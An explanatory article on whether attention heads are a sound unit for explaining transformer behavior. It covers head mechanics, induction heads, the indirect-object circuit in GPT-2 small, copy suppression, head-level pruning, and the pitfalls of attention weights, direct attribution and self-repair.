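# Are Attention Heads the Right Unit for Explaining Model Behavior?

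## What is an attention head, and what would make it a good unit of explanation?

An attention head is a part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current large language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, predicts the next one. Most of its components process each token position separately, but attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. If the right prediction after a pronoun depends on a name several words back, some head has to carry information about that name forward.

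Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, has relied heavily on attention heads. A typical explanation names a few heads, assigns each a function, and shows that intervening on them changes the model's behavior. Such an explanation depends on first choosing which parts of the model to name. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) lists heads, single neurons, directions in vector space and circuits among the candidate units, and warns that analyses built on a wrong assumption about the basic units are "doomed".

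### The residual stream

At every token position, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that piece of text. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into scores for the possible next tokens. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information to one another through it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

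The residual stream has no privileged basis, which means that rotating the whole space, and every weight matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single dimension of the stream is therefore a poor candidate for a unit of explanation.

### One head, step by step

A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Write $x_i$ for the residual vector at position $i$, and $d_{head}$ for the head's internal width, often 64 or 128. To compute its output at position $i$, the head goes through these steps:

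1. It multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at position $i$ and all earlier positions by $W_K$ to get a key for each.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$. This gives one score per position.
3. A softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The weights are positive and sum to one. Together they form the attention pattern.
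4. It multiplies each position's vector by $W_V$ to get a value, and averages the values using the weights.
5. It multiplies that average by $W_O$, which brings it back to the full width of the stream, and adds the result at position $i$.

The query and key matrices only ever act as a pair, and so do the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each pair together:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

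The QK circuit determines where the head attends. The OV circuit determines what it copies from there and what it writes. For a layer with $H$ heads the whole update is

$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A^h_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W^h_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right)$$

This leaves out bias terms and the normalization that models apply to the stream before each layer. Textbooks and code usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the sum above. Programmers prefer the stacked version because it runs faster.

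A thought experiment from Elhage and colleagues supports treating "where" and "what" separately. They imagine running a model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has only attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens (ignoring normalization), so the only difficult part left to explain is how the patterns arise.

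### A worked example

Suppose a simplified model reads the sentence "Ann hurt herself", with one token per word and a residual stream of four numbers. The first number marks a name, the second a verb and the third a reflexive pronoun, while the fourth starts out empty. Real models have no such tidy labels. The head has a width of 1, so each query, key and value is a single number, and dividing by the square root of the width has no effect.

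The query matrix reads the third number and multiplies it by 2.08, a figure that makes the weights come out round. The key matrix reads the first number. The value matrix takes the first number plus twice the second. At "herself" the query is 2.08, and the rest follows:

| Token | Residual vector | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.08 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
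| hurt | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| herself | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The exponentials of the scores are about 8, 1 and 1, which sum to 10, so the weights are about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The weighted values sum to 1.0. If the output matrix writes this sum into the fourth slot, the head's output is (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplied out, $W_{QK}$ is a four-by-four table with a single nonzero entry, 2.08, in the row for pronouns and the column for names. This entry shows that the head attends from pronouns to names.

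A second head has the same query, but its key matrix reads the verb slot. Its weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Its value is the second number, so its weighted average is 0.8. Its output matrix writes half of that into the second slot and half into the fourth, which gives an output of (0, 0.4, 0, 0.4). The two heads' outputs sum to (0, 0.4, 0, 1.4), and adding this to the stream at "herself" changes it from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0.4, 1, 1.4).

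Neither head used the other's result, and their order makes no difference. But once their outputs are added, the fourth slot holds 1.4, and nothing in the stream shows that 1.0 of it came from the first head.

### What favors the head

Doubling the query matrix in the example and halving the key matrix leaves every score the same. A wider head has far more of this freedom, because replacing $W_Q$ with $SW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $S^{-\top}W_K$ leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged for any invertible matrix $S$. The same is true of the value and output matrices. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts $d_{head}^2$ redundant degrees of freedom in each pair of matrices. That is half of all the weights in a layer with one full-width head, and a sixteenth in a layer with eight heads. So individual dimensions inside a head, such as the seventeenth query dimension,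 are mostly arbitrary.

Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this restricts remixing on the query-key side to separate two-dimensional planes. It doesn't restrict remixing on the value-output side.

Remixing weights across heads, by contrast, generally changes what the layer computes. Tran and colleagues start from an earlier theorem about two attention layers that compute the same function on every input. If all the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads within a layer share the same $W_{QK}$, then the two layers must have the same number of heads and can differ only in the order of the heads and in the remixing inside each one. These conditions hold for all but a negligible set of possible weights. The 2026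 paper extends the theorem to rotary encoding.

This is true because of the softmax. Without it, two heads with the same OV circuit would merge into a single wider head whose QK matrix is the sum of theirs. The softmax prevents this because a sum of exponentials is not the exponential of a sum. The proof clears the softmax denominators and shows that the remaining exponential terms cannot cancel. A head is the smallest part of the layer with its own softmax, and the layer's behavior alone is enough to determine which heads it has.

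This supports using heads as units, but it concerns only attention patterns, and two quite different jobs could share one pattern. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one can replace a head with two heads that have the same QK circuit, one carrying a fraction $\alpha$ of the OV matrix and the other the remaining $1-\alpha$. (The theorem excludes such duplicates by requiring distinct $W_{QK}$ matrices.) By the same algebra, one could split the OV matrix into pieces that write entirely different things, so the mathematics gives no reason to treat the whole OV matrix as the smallest unit.

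Heads are also practical to study, because the model's architecture already defines them and there are few of them. BERT, an early language model, has 144, so a researcher can remove each in turn and see what happens. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units that causal studies of networks use. It lists among the main advantages of heads that they are easy to enumerate and that they often encode relationships between tokens.

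### What counts against it

Developers choose the number of heads before training, and usually divide the width of the stream by that number to get the width of each head. Most of the small models in Elhage and colleagues' study have twelve heads of width 64, and one has 32 heads of width 128. No property of language determines either number. Morrow describes the choice as a trade-off in which wide heads can express richer matching rules, while narrow heads waste fewer parameters. If a model had thirteen useful rules for moving information but only twelve heads, at least one head would have to carry out more than one rule.

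In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) would like to find a different unit, the "attentional feature", which amounts to one rule for where to attend and what information to move. They expect these features to resemble heads, but nobody knows how to extract them from an attention layer as reliably as existing methods extract features from other layers.

Using one head for more than one task sometimes causes errors. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head's QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit then promotes both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's effect depends on "keep" and not on which word is attending to it, so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

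Many recent models blur the boundaries between heads further by using grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (2023) introduced. The query heads form groups, and each group shares one key head and one value head. In the extreme case, the whole layer shares a single key head and a single value head. *GQA* converts a trained model to that form by averaging the key matrices and the value matrices of all the heads and then training a little longer. The query head is still the smallest part with its own attention pattern, since each one has its own softmax, and it also keeps its own output matrix. But the smallest self-contained set of weights is now the group, and as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes, any rotation of the value dimensions has to be the same for every head in the group.

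### The rest of the vocabulary

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer follows each attention layer and works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. A neuron's output is much simpler to describe than a head's, because a neuron writes along a single fixed direction, while a head can write along as many independent directions as it has dimensions.

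A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers have used the word for neurons, directions in activation space and nodes in a circuit, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Today the word most often means a direction. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which works as long as only a few features are active at once. One symptom is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

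Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attempt to undo superposition. An SAE is a separate network that learns to approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers treat each direction as a feature. A transcoder also uses only a few learned features at a time, but it predicts a layer's output from its input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only describes a vector that the model has already computed.

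Researchers study what a part of a model does by intervening on it. Ablation removes the part's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average, or its value on another input. The average is often safer than zero, which can push the model into states that never occur in normal use. Activation patching runs the model on two inputs and copies a part's activation from one run into the other. If copying a head's output from "Tom hurt himself" into "Ann hurt herself" makes the model continue with "he", that head carried some information about who was hurt.

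A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's parts that someone claims is responsible for a behavior. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces what the full model does.

### Five tests for a unit

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats the usefulness of any way of dividing up a network as an empirical hypothesis, one that experiments can falsify. That requires some agreement on what would count as failure. For circuits, Mueller and colleagues list faithfulness, generalization, completeness, minimality and interpretability. Five related tests apply to the units from which people build circuits:

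1. It has one describable function. Someone can write down what the unit does, precisely enough that the description could turn out to be wrong.
2. Researchers can change it without changing the others. Editing a shared key matrix fails this at once, since it alters every head in the group. There are subtler failures too. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that heads interact through the residual stream and that later parts of the model compensate for missing ones.
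3. Each input needs only a few of them. An explanation that calls on most of the units every time is hardly shorter than the model. Heads make this awkward to judge because softmax weights always sum to one, so a head has no off switch. What Elhage and colleagues see instead is heads resting on some default token whose value vector is small.
4. Its description holds across the data. A head that picks out the answer in multiple-choice questions may be doing something broader, or something unrelated, on ordinary text.
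5. The units together reproduce the model. Put all the pieces back and the original behavior should return.

A unit can easily meet some of these criteria while failing others. Whole layers reproduce the model perfectly, and there are only a few dozen of them, but no one can state a layer's function in a sentence. Single weights also reproduce the model perfectly, but any explanation would need billions of them.

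Heads have one advantage over units that researchers have to learn separately. The layer formula is an exact identity, so heads and MLP layers together reproduce the model with no error, which no SAE or transcoder can match. An explanation that keeps six heads and discards the rest loses this advantage, and researchers then have to test whether those six still produce the behavior.

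## What has head-by-head analysis explained?

The best-understood job of an attention head is continuing a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", a language model will usually give "Dursley" a high probability as the next word. Elhage and colleagues traced this ability in small attention-only models to heads working in pairs, and called the second head of each pair an induction head.

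### Induction heads

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Treating each word as one token, the pair works like this:

1. At "Dursley", the previous-token head attends one position back and writes information about "Mrs" into the residual stream.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head forms its query from the current token, "Mrs".
3. The induction head's key matrix reads what the previous-token head wrote at each position. The key at "Dursley" therefore encodes "Mrs", and it matches the query.
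4. The induction head attends to "Dursley", and its OV circuit raises the score of that token as the next word.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output becomes part of the later head's key. If $x$ stands for the token embeddings, the induction head's score between positions $i$ and $j$ contains the term

$$x_i^\top\, W^{ind}_{QK}\, W^{prev}_{OV}\, x_{j-1}$$

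which is large when the token at $i$ matches the token just before $j$. In a one-layer model the key at $j$ depends only on the token at $j$, so this term doesn't exist. Induction heads duly appeared in the two-layer models and not in the one-layer ones.

To check the account, Elhage and colleagues gave a model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing English doesn't help with such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current one. The weights also support the account. If the matrix product in the formula matches each token with itself, its eigenvalues should be mostly positive, and the same holds for an OV circuit that copies. The induction heads scored at the extreme high end on both measures. A software bug had hidden some of the links between heads. The corrected figure shows that two of the induction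 heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so trained models can use more than the minimal pair of heads.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found the same link from the weights alone, using a different measure. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, they calculated how much the directions one head writes to overlap with the directions another head reads from. They compared the top two previous-token heads and the top two induction heads of a two-layer model with all the others. On the key side, the overlap was large only between the two previous-token heads and the top induction head.

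Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suggested more broadly that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict later tokens better by using what came earlier. They measured it as the gap in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly from under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same window. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which the passage repeats, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

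Timing alone can't settle the matter. The models might have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would have made induction heads and several other mechanisms possible at once. So Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction easier, by letting each head $h$ blend the key at a position with the key before it:

$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\, k_{j-1}^h$$

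Here $\alpha^h$ is a number the model learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models then did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they had without the change. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

They did no ablations on their largest models, and they describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some causal evidence at a larger scale, though on artificial token sequences. Zeroing every induction head reduced accuracy to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance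 but lost most of its accuracy. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

Theoretical work also addresses why training produces this mechanism. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal version of the task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found that three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head. The time it takes for the head to appear grows with the square of the context length.

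Of the five tests for a unit, induction heads do best on describable function. The description is short, precise and easy to refute if wrong, and it holds even on random tokens. Induction heads do less well on independence. An induction head cannot find its target without the previous-token head, and the previous-token head's contribution is hard to interpret without knowing which later head reads it, so the description belongs to the pair at least as much as to either head.

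### Identifying the indirect object

Induction is a simple algorithm, and the clearest evidence for it comes from small models. It is harder to explain a piece of ordinary language use through heads in a model that has not been simplified. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Interpretability in the Wild* with GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), where the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

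Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two scores, known as the logit difference, was 3.56. The proposed explanation is that the model finds all the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues assign this work to 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes:

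| Class | Typical attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | From the word after the first "John" back to "John" | Record which token came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Send the same signal by another route |
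| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | From the last word to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Varied | Take over if the name movers are missing |

They found these heads by working backward from the output with a method they call path patching. They first run the model on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names and record one head's output. They then run the model on the original sentence, substituting the recorded output only along the direct route from that head to a chosen target. The route can pass through MLP layers but not through other attention heads. If the logit difference falls sharply, the route matters.

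Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affected the output scores. Three stood out as helpful: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero). These are the name movers. To test the label, they passed names directly through each head's OV circuit. The name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They then looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads. Looking for heads that affected the S-inhibition heads' values led back to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

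This last step showed that the signal reaching the S-inhibition heads mainly carries the position of the first "John", with little information about which name is there. The study of small models had not suggested this. Altering the position information in the earlier heads' outputs did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name but keeping its position did under 8% as much. The induction heads in this circuit therefore act as pointers to a position, although they were originally described as predicting the next token. A correct description of what a head does on one kind of text may not cover how the model uses it on another.

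Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit on three criteria, including faithfulness and minimality. To test faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average on sentences with the same template but unrelated names. The logit difference dropped by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Minimality requires every head in the circuit to affect performance once some set of other heads is removed. All of them did, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

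Completeness is much harder to satisfy. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should reduce the performance of both equally. This held when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst set by adding one head at a time, they found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

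A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score. This was closer than the 26-head circuit, even though the model demonstrably uses the omitted heads. A circuit can therefore get a good faithfulness score by omitting a helpful head and a harmful one together.

The circuit did lead to a usable prediction. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating that name too should confuse it. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

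uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree. They paired 1,000 IOI sentences with 1,000 others and, for each of the million pairs, replaced everything outside the circuit with its value on the other sentence. They then compared the two sets of predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. The worst cases often involved a romantic object, "kiss" or "necklace", and the authors suspect that other parts of the model become active in such sentences. A circuit for another task, completing a range of years with a later year, held up better, with an average of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction agreed with the model's.

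This test is stricter than the original because it measures KL divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of the logit difference between two names, and because the replacement sentences could mention a different place and object. A circuit could therefore score badly on it and still correctly explain the choice between "Mary" and "John". Even so, the average divergence was already high on sentences from the task the circuit was meant to explain, which had only eight possible objects.

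Wang and colleagues could describe the functions of most of the 26 heads in their IOI work. Those 26 are only 18% of the model's heads, and they account for 1.1% of the possible combinations of a head and a token position. All the sentences came from 15 templates, so the work does not establish that the descriptions hold for other sentences. The 26 heads also do not reproduce the behavior on their own. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer in place, and removing all the MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task.

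### One head across a whole dataset

The two negative name movers were puzzling because they consistently lowered the score of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads hedge against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what one of these heads, 10.7, does on ordinary text from OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data.

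They argue that head 10.7 counteracts naive copying. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a repeat of "love" because the word has just occurred. The head then attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". The head has no special connection with names. In IOI sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which also occurs earlier, so the head suppresses it by the same rule, even though "Mary" is the right answer.

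The weights support both halves of this description. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the OV circuit would write if the head attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. They also used the QK circuit to calculate which token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, it was the predicted token itself.

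They then measured how much of the head's behavior the description captures, by deleting everything the head does except copy suppression:

- Of the earlier tokens, they kept the head's output only from the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They replaced the rest with averages.
- From each output they kept, they retained only the part that lowers the score of the attended token.

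They compared the resulting predictions with the full model's, and did the same after replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

where $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions. The result was 76.9%. Applying only the restriction on where the head attends gave 95.2%, and applying only the restriction on what it writes gave 81.1%. Most of the unexplained remainder therefore lies in what the head writes. In the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most, the description accounted for 88.1% of the effect.

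The 76.9% figure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which is most but not all of its effect on the loss. The measurement also keeps the head's real attention weights on the tokens that pass the filter, so it does not test whether anyone can predict how strongly the head will act. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain how strongly it acts.

Even so, the study replaced two narrower labels with one broader one. Olsson and colleagues had described heads that do the reverse of induction heads, lowering the score of the token that followed the current token last time. McDougall and colleagues found that heads which do this on repeated random tokens also tend to suppress names in the IOI task. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 ranked highest on both measures. "Negative name mover" accurately described the head's behavior on the IOI data but would have been a poor guide to what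 it does anywhere else.

Among studies of single heads, this is the strongest evidence that one description can hold across the data, but it doesn't show that head 10.7 is typical. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite 10.7 as a head with several functions because it also scores highly as an induction head. Copy suppression might explain that score too, since on repeated text the token the model is about to copy is usually the one an induction head would attend to. The remaining 23% of the head's direct effect still has no description.

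### Pruning and replacing heads

Engineers care about heads for a different reason. If a few heads account for most of a model's performance, the model can run with less computation without the rest. Groups led by Voita and Michel tested this in 2019. Kadem and Zheng recount that Michel's group removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most contributed very little to performance. Voita's group trained models with a switch on each head and a penalty for leaving switches on. This showed which heads the model needed most. Many of the remaining heads had recognizable roles, such as attending to neighboring positions, grammatical relations or rare words.

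These studies show that heads differ greatly in importance, so explanations may need only a few of them. The studies are weaker evidence about what each head does. Kadem and Zheng point out that two heads doing the same job can each look dispensable when removed alone, even if the model needs at least one of them.

*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used head-level analysis to redesign a more recent model, Qwen3-1.7B. Full attention compares every token with all earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Linear attention takes less because it compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, but it is worse at retrieving exact details. Many hybrid models use full attention in some layers and linear attention in the others, whereas *HydraHead* chose between them for each head.

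To decide which heads should keep full attention, they hid a number in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it. They made a second version with a different number, and patched each head's output from the second version into a run on the first. They held the outputs of later attention layers fixed so that other heads could not compensate. Of the 448 heads, 29 were critical, meaning that patching one of them reduced the model's preference for the right number by at least 1%. For another 407, the reduction was less than half a percent each. Ten of the 28 layers contained both a critical head and several replaceable ones, so choosing by whole layers would have kept full attention in some replaceable heads or removed it from some critical ones.

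Knocking out only the few highest-ranked heads made retrieval collapse, while knocking out the same number at random left it nearly perfect. The ranking also proved useful in building the new model. Each of these versions kept full attention in a quarter of the heads and went through the same retraining:

| Heads that keep full attention | Retrieval accuracy, 16,000–32,000 tokens | Retrieval accuracy, 64,000–256,000 tokens |
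|---|---|---|
| A fixed quarter of every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% |
| Random heads across the model | 59.4% | 33.0% |
| The most important heads in each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| The most important heads across the model | 98.7% | 81.7% |

The comparison with layer-by-layer designs is less one-sided. The best of these, which used a different kind of linear attention, reached 89.1% on the shorter texts and 85.0% on the longer ones. The final version of HydraHead reached 98.5% and 87.5%, but it used 40% more memory for past tokens. HydraHead's clearest advantage was on hard reasoning tasks, where it scored 31.0% against 19.8%.

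HydraHead is good evidence that heads are a better unit than layers for locating retrieval, and that retrieval depends on few of them. It doesn't describe what the 29 critical heads compute, and a head it classes as "replaceable" may still have a function, since the term means only that linear attention can take over after retraining. The importance scores also didn't capture everything that mattered. When Tan and colleagues kept full attention in only one head in eight, choosing heads purely by score left many layers with none, and accuracy on the longer texts was 58.1%. Accuracy rose to 81.0% when they required at least one full-attention head in every layer, even though this meant dropping some higher-scoring heads elsewhere.

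## When do measurements on heads mislead?

Tan and colleagues ranked the heads for HydraHead by patching them one at a time. Scores like these can mislead even if every head has only one function, because the effect of changing a head depends on how the rest of the model responds.

Suppose a model scores 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and only two heads, A and B, affect the answer. In one version of the model, either head is enough to produce a right answer, while a second version needs both.

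| | Either head is enough | The answer requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two costs | 0 | 2 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 |

The pair is worth 1 in both versions, but the single-head scores add up to 0 in one and 2 in the other. Kadem and Zheng note that common faithfulness tests assume removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. Heads A and B violate that assumption in both versions.

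The obvious remedy is to remove heads together as well as separately, but this soon takes a lot of compute. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and many more larger groups. Another option is to average the effect of removing a head first and the effect of removing it second. Each head then scores one half in both versions, and the scores add up to 1 as they should. But the average no longer shows whether the heads can substitute for each other or depend on each other.

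### Attention weights

A head's attention pattern shows how much weight each position gets, but a position's contribution to the head's output also depends on its value. In the "Ann hurt herself" example, the first head gave "hurt" and "herself" equal weight, but only "hurt" added anything to the output. The pattern is the easiest thing to observe about a head, and early studies often treated it as an explanation, assuming that a word must matter if a head attends mostly to it.

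Attention patterns are most misleading at attention sinks, tokens on which many heads place much of their weight whatever the text is about. The sink is often the first token in the text. Elhage and colleagues observed heads attending to such tokens by default. In a picture of the attention pattern, a sink looks like the most important token in the text, although it may add almost nothing to the residual stream.

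Different attention patterns can also produce the same output. A head of width 64 averages value vectors with 64 entries each. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the 1,000 weights must meet 64 conditions to keep that average fixed, plus one more to sum to one. This leaves at least 935 independent directions in which the weights could shift slightly without changing the head's output.

Kadem and Zheng recount a 2019 dispute about whether attention patterns explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace showed that attention patterns very different from a model's own could lead to the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often changed the prediction little, while removing lightly attended ones sometimes ruined it. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded by separating two properties of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it matches what people expect, and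 faithful if it correctly describes what the model uses. An attention pattern can have either property without the other.

The experiments in this dispute mainly used older recurrent networks with an added attention layer, but the arithmetic above applies to any transformer head. An attention pattern is therefore only a hypothesis about what matters, and someone still has to test it by intervening. The pattern may still have helped produce the answer, even if a different pattern would have given the same one.

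A better observational measure includes the value. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, credit each position $s$ in proportion to

$$\alpha_s \,\langle U_s - \bar{U},\, d_t \rangle$$

where $\alpha_s$ is the attention weight, $U_s$ is the value after the output matrix, $\bar{U}$ is the average value, and $d_t$ is the direction that raises the score of the predicted token. A sink whose value does little to favor the token gets little credit. Even so, this measure credits a position, and by the middle layers the vector there also holds information from elsewhere. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but what they mostly pick up is the position of the first one.

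### Direct effects

Direct logit attribution uses the same direction $d_t$ to score whole components. It takes the vector $c_h$ that head $h$ adds at the last position and computes $\langle c_h, d_t \rangle$. This requires only one run of the model. If the final normalization stays fixed, the results for all components add up to the token's score.

The method leaves out any effect a head has through later layers. The duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit write at the second "John", and only a later attention head can carry that information to the last word, so their direct effect on the prediction is exactly zero.

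McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish three quantities:

- **Total effect:** the change in the output when researchers alter a part and let everything after it respond.
- **Direct effect:** the change when they alter the part but hold all the others at their original values.
- **Indirect effect:** the change when they keep the part at its original value but give the others the values they would take after the alteration.

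In a language model with 7 billion parameters, tested on 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, ablating whole early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Direct logit attribution would have made these layers look unimportant.

It can also exaggerate a component's effect, because later layers may remove part of what the component wrote. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the vectors from neighboring layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors were equally long, the second would cancel about a fifth of the first. Vectors from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

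This happens without any ablation, and training produces it. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed how strongly one layer contributed, the next layer adjusted its correction. They measured layers, so their results don't show how much of any particular head's output survives. GPT-2, which the IOI and copy suppression studies used, was one of the two model families without the effect.

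One remedy is to trace credit backward through the later components. Chen and colleagues start with each component's direct effect and divide it among the earlier components that determined where a head attended or which neurons became active. They repeat this until all the credit reaches the input tokens. Their method needs only one run, and in GPT-2 small it recovered the three kinds of connection between heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. It also gave the indirect object more credit than any other token on 97 of 100 IOI prompts.

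This solution is incomplete because, after the first step, the basic version divides credit by attention weight alone, which brings back the problem of large weights on small values. Chen and colleagues also test versions that take the values into account. Path patching avoids the problem by intervening on each route, but it needs a separate run for each one.

### Self-repair

Ablation measures a head's total effect, including its effect through later parts of the model, which direct logit attribution misses. McGrath and colleagues found that for most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large.

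The reason is self-repair, which Wang and colleagues had already found in the backup name movers of the IOI circuit. McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after. In one example, ablating layer 18 substantially increased the direct effect of layer 20. They call this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

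Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But the model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

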